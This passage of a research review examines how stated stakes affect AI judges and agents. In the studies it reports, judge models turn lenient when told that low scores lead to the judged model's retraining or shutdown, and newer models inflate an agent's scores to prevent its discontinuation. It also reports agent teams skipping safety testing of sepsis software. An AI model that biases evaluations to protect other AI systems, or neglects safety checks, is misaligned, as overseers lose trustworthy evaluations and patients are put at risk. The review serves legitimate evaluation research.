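A judge might still take more care when told that the stakes are high, out of habit. Models learn from text by people, who often describe taking more care when lives or money are at stake. Training with rewards can also create habits. If developers reward correct verdicts and penalize long reasoning, a model may learn to be brief wherever brevity rarely loses it a reward. The inequality may therefore describe training better than later use, because training can include checks, rewards and a penalty for length. A judge whose careless verdicts often went uncorrected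 in training could remain careless whatever it was later told about the stakes.

### Consequences for the model being judged

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested what happens when an AI judge is told that its scores will affect the model it is judging. They used the same 1,520 answers throughout. The prompts came from HarmBench and WildGuard, which test safety, and MT-Bench, which consists of ordinary questions. For each set, they used equal numbers of good answers, subtly flawed answers, refusals and plainly harmful answers. For example, a good answer about household chemicals gave safety advice, while a subtly flawed one described the reactions but left out the advice.

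Three judges marked every answer safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The baseline was only "You are a helpful AI assistant." Each of the other three added a notice that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down permanently, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

The verdicts mostly became more lenient. On HarmBench, the share of borderline harmful answers marked unsafe fell for all three judges under every notice, by 5.9 percentage points on average. The largest fall on the safety prompts, from 33.1% to 23.3%, came when a version of DeepSeek-R1 read the notice about deployment.

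The pattern was weaker on WildGuard, where the average fall for borderline answers was only 1.3 points and one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, never became more lenient toward them. Gupta and colleagues count 58 lenient results among 72 comparisons on the two safety sets, but they include comparisons where nothing changed. Their detailed tables show 46 falls, 10 unchanged rates and 16 rises. The comparisons are also not independent, because each group of three shares a baseline. If the baseline instructions happened to make a judge unusually strict, all three notices would appear to make it lenient.

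On MT-Bench, the judges usually marked fewer flawed answers unsafe after a notice, but they marked more refusals unsafe in all nine comparisons. Refusing an ordinary question is unhelpful, so a judge could reasonably object to it. Still, the increase doesn't fit a general tendency to be lenient when a model's future is at stake.

### A higher threshold or less care

Fewer "unsafe" verdicts could mean that the judges read less carefully or that they required more evidence before calling an answer unsafe. Researchers studying rare faults use formulas for sensitivity and threshold that can help distinguish these explanations. The table applies the formulas to DeepSeek-R1 on HarmBench, counting borderline answers as faulty and good answers as sound.

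| Notice | Borderline answers marked unsafe | Good answers marked unsafe | Sensitivity | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.1% | 9.4% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Retraining | 26.0% | 6.0% | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| Shutdown | 30.8% | 5.5% | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Deployment | 23.3% | 8.1% | 0.67 | 1.06 |

The threshold for marking an answer unsafe rose under every notice. Sensitivity rose under two notices and fell under one, but with about 150 answers of each kind, these changes in sensitivity could be chance. So the judge seems to have required more evidence, and there is little sign that it judged less carefully. The borderline answers also have no agreed right verdict, so marking fewer of them unsafe isn't clearly less accurate.

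If the judges were weighing consequences, as jurors may when their thresholds shift, the notices should have had different effects. The threat of shutdown should raise the threshold for an "unsafe" verdict because it makes a wrongful one worse. Deployment to millions makes a wrongful "safe" verdict worse, so it should lower that threshold. Gupta and colleagues expected stricter verdicts when judges were told about deployment, but found more lenient ones. They suggest that training has taught models to avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important.

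A simpler possibility is that the judges reacted to other parts of the notices. Each notice began with the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described the evaluation, for example as a critical safety audit, while the baseline did neither. A better comparison would describe the same audit without mentioning any consequences. The researchers also ran DeepSeek-R1 with some randomness in its output, and they report no second run of the baseline to show how much the verdicts vary by chance.

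DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning, so Gupta and colleagues ran a keyword search of 4,560 of its judgments for references to the notices. They found none, and conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the notices' influence. But a keyword search misses paraphrases. The lack of any matches is also surprising, because the list included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which a judge might use when discussing a harmful answer. The search may have failed, or some of the reasoning may have been missing. This judge's results are also incomplete on MT-Bench, where they cover at most 13 of the 80 flawed answers and 11 of the 80 refusals, and none of the other two kinds.

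Measuring the length of that reasoning with and without each notice would have given some evidence about effort, but the paper doesn't report it.

All three judges were old models by 2026, and there seems to be no direct replication on newer ones. The closest evidence is about models favoring other models, which Potter and colleagues (2026) described in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. A later replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found that newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes inflated an agent's scores when a low score would end its use. They did this to a similar extent for a human employee who would be fired for a low score. This supports the idea that stated consequences can bias a newer model's verdicts, but it doesn't show how carefully the model examined the work.

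### Promised rewards and stated penalties

Some users have long believed that offering a chatbot a tip improves its answers. After a social media post recommended this, *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested offers of $1 to $1,000 on models that are now very old.

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with 23 models. Each model made 20 attempts at each of eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Accuracy was 68.1% when the prompt said there was no payment and 68.6% when it promised $0.50 for each correct answer. Telling the models to act as human participants made no difference either. With 3,680 answers in each group, the promise of payment is unlikely to raise average accuracy by more than about 3 points.

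Reasoning models write more for some questions than for others, so Belotti and colleagues go too far when they conclude that models have no effort to adjust because each query sets off a fixed process. Their experiment also limited each response to 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, which left little room for extra effort on hard puzzles. All the models already got every addition right, so extra effort could not have improved their accuracy there. The researchers recorded token use but compared only accuracy between the offers.

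Emotional appeals have had similarly small effects. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) found that adding encouragement, joy, anger or insecurity to a prompt changed accuracy by about 2% at most. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) also found small average changes, which varied between tasks and models.

Telling a model that mistakes will be penalized may not make it more cautious. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models either answer a question or decline. A right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. Yet models including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash still answered almost everything, and neither their accuracy nor their stated confidence changed much. On a set of very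 hard questions, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, well below the 99% threshold.

The models' scores improved when Wang and colleagues themselves applied the right threshold to the models' stated confidence. A company could likewise ask an AI judge for the probability of a fault and choose the cutoff itself. The company would have to check that the judge's probabilities were accurate enough for this.

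*I-CALM* (2026) reports a similar experiment with GPT-5 mini on factual questions. Multiplying the penalty for a wrong answer by 100 left the error rate among answered questions almost unchanged, at 42.5% compared with 41.8%. Multiplying the reward for declining by 100 reduced it to 28.5%. That reward was then 40 times the reward for a right answer, so a model maximizing its reward would have declined every question. Scaling all the payoffs by the same factor had almost no effect. The theory predicts that the decision threshold would stay the same, but higher stakes should also have made extra care more worthwhile. Extra care may not help much, however, when a model doesn't know a fact.

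*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several experiments suggesting that how a prompt offers the option to decline can matter more than the penalty for mistakes. Some models respond to a stated confidence threshold, though imprecisely. In one experiment, large models declined more often as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even when it only had to be 10% sure to answer. Adding a "cannot tell" option might therefore change an AI judge's verdicts more than a warning about the penalty for mistakes.

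### Whether reasoning follows the stakes

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, measured effort directly, whereas the studies of rewards and penalties infer it from accuracy or answers. They gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 math problems, each exam with a single budget of reasoning tokens. To test the effect of stakes, they randomly assigned each problem a value from 1 to 15 points. To get the highest score, a model should have spent more of its budget on the high-value problems it could solve.

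The table shows how closely the number of tokens used on a problem followed each of the problem's features, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| Feature of the problem | 5 problems | 10 problems | 20 problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points it was worth | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Later position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |

Models can vary their effort, contrary to what Belotti and colleagues suggest, but they hardly vary it with the stated stakes. The models worked through the problems roughly in order and ran short of budget. In the longest exams, the five open models made a serious attempt at only 40% of the problems on average. When asked to plan, the models spread their reasoning more evenly but didn't direct it toward the most valuable problems.

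An AI judge that receives 20 cases in one prompt might neglect the last ones in the same way, however important they are. Giving each case its own prompt and budget would avoid this. But the tests used math problems, and five of the seven models were fairly small and old, so stronger judges could respond more to the stakes.

### Agents that leave safety to the team

Like people, AI agents may try less hard when others share the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to build software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging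 one cost $500, so catching 95% of cases among the test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, and the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

With some models, software built by teams caught a much smaller share of cases than software built by a single agent. The share was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview and 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, but only 1 point lower with Sonnet 4.6. To find out why, the researchers had a model read the agents' transcripts. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, even though a test by any one of a team's nine agents would have counted. They were also less likely to discover that the software missed patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem once they had found it.

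The researchers then changed how the teams worked. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting views. The table shows the average gain over an ordinary team across five models. Gains are in percentage points of patients caught or of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis gain | Share of that gain linked to testing, finding and fixing | Recommender gain |
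| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder whom the manager made responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, set out what the system had to achieve. Using both was the most reliable arrangement. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did requiring coders to refer concerns to the manager.

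Requiring each piece of work to be approved by AI reviewers didn't reliably help either, even when the reviewers were instructed to test the safety of the whole system. A company therefore can't assume that another AI judge will make up for the first agents' carelessness.

The lead and the document seem to have worked differently. A lead changed effort by making teams more likely to test the software and fix it. The document hardly affected testing, and Srinivasan and colleagues think it made the agents more cautious. Software that treats more patients catches more cases even if it is no better at telling who is ill, so a higher score here can result from a lower threshold for treatment.

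The evidence that less checking caused the worse results is incomplete. The researchers assigned the arrangements but observed the testing without controlling it. The model that read the transcripts also had access to the software's performance results, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the recommender task, testing, finding and fixing accounted for only 16% of the difference between teams and single agents.

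Less checking also doesn't have to mean loafing. The manager gave each coder one part of the software, so a coder who worked only on that part was following instructions. The manager of a human team would have the same problem if nobody's job included testing the whole product.

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) reports that some models also become less accurate when a prompt describes other agents working on the problem. This is weak evidence of loafing, because the other agents endorsed a wrong answer, and the models sometimes worked out the right answer but then conformed and gave the wrong one.

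### An experiment on stakes and checking

No published study appears to vary the stakes of an AI judge's verdict and measure how much the judge checks. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could give a judge cases with attached files, some with a fault that shows only in a file and some with no fault, and add to its instructions, at random, one statement about what the verdict will do.

| Added statement | What it changes |
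| --- | --- |
| This is a safety audit (no consequences mentioned) | Nothing, for comparison |
| Nobody will use this verdict | The decisive probability falls to zero |
| A person will check this verdict before anyone acts on it | The decisive probability falls, and the chance of a check rises |
| This verdict is final | The decisive probability rises to one |
| A low score will shut down the model | Wrongful rejection does more harm |
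| A high score will release the model to millions of people | Wrongful approval does more harm |

The researchers would record the judge's reasoning tokens, files opened, tests run, faults caught and false alarms. If being told that its verdict is final made the judge more careful, it should open more files and catch more faults without raising more false alarms. If the statement only lowered its threshold for reporting a fault, catches and false alarms should both rise while the number of files opened stayed the same. Running the comparison version several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

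With about 1,100 cases for each version of the statement, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 75% in how often the judge opened the relevant file. Grading a proof with Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort cost about 14 cents. At that price, testing all six versions would cost less than $1,000, though reading attached files would add to this.

Like participants in the jury studies, an AI judge can't verify what it is told about the consequences of its verdict and may doubt it. Researchers could look for such doubts in the judge's reasoning and repeat the experiment with cases that closely resemble the judge's ordinary work.
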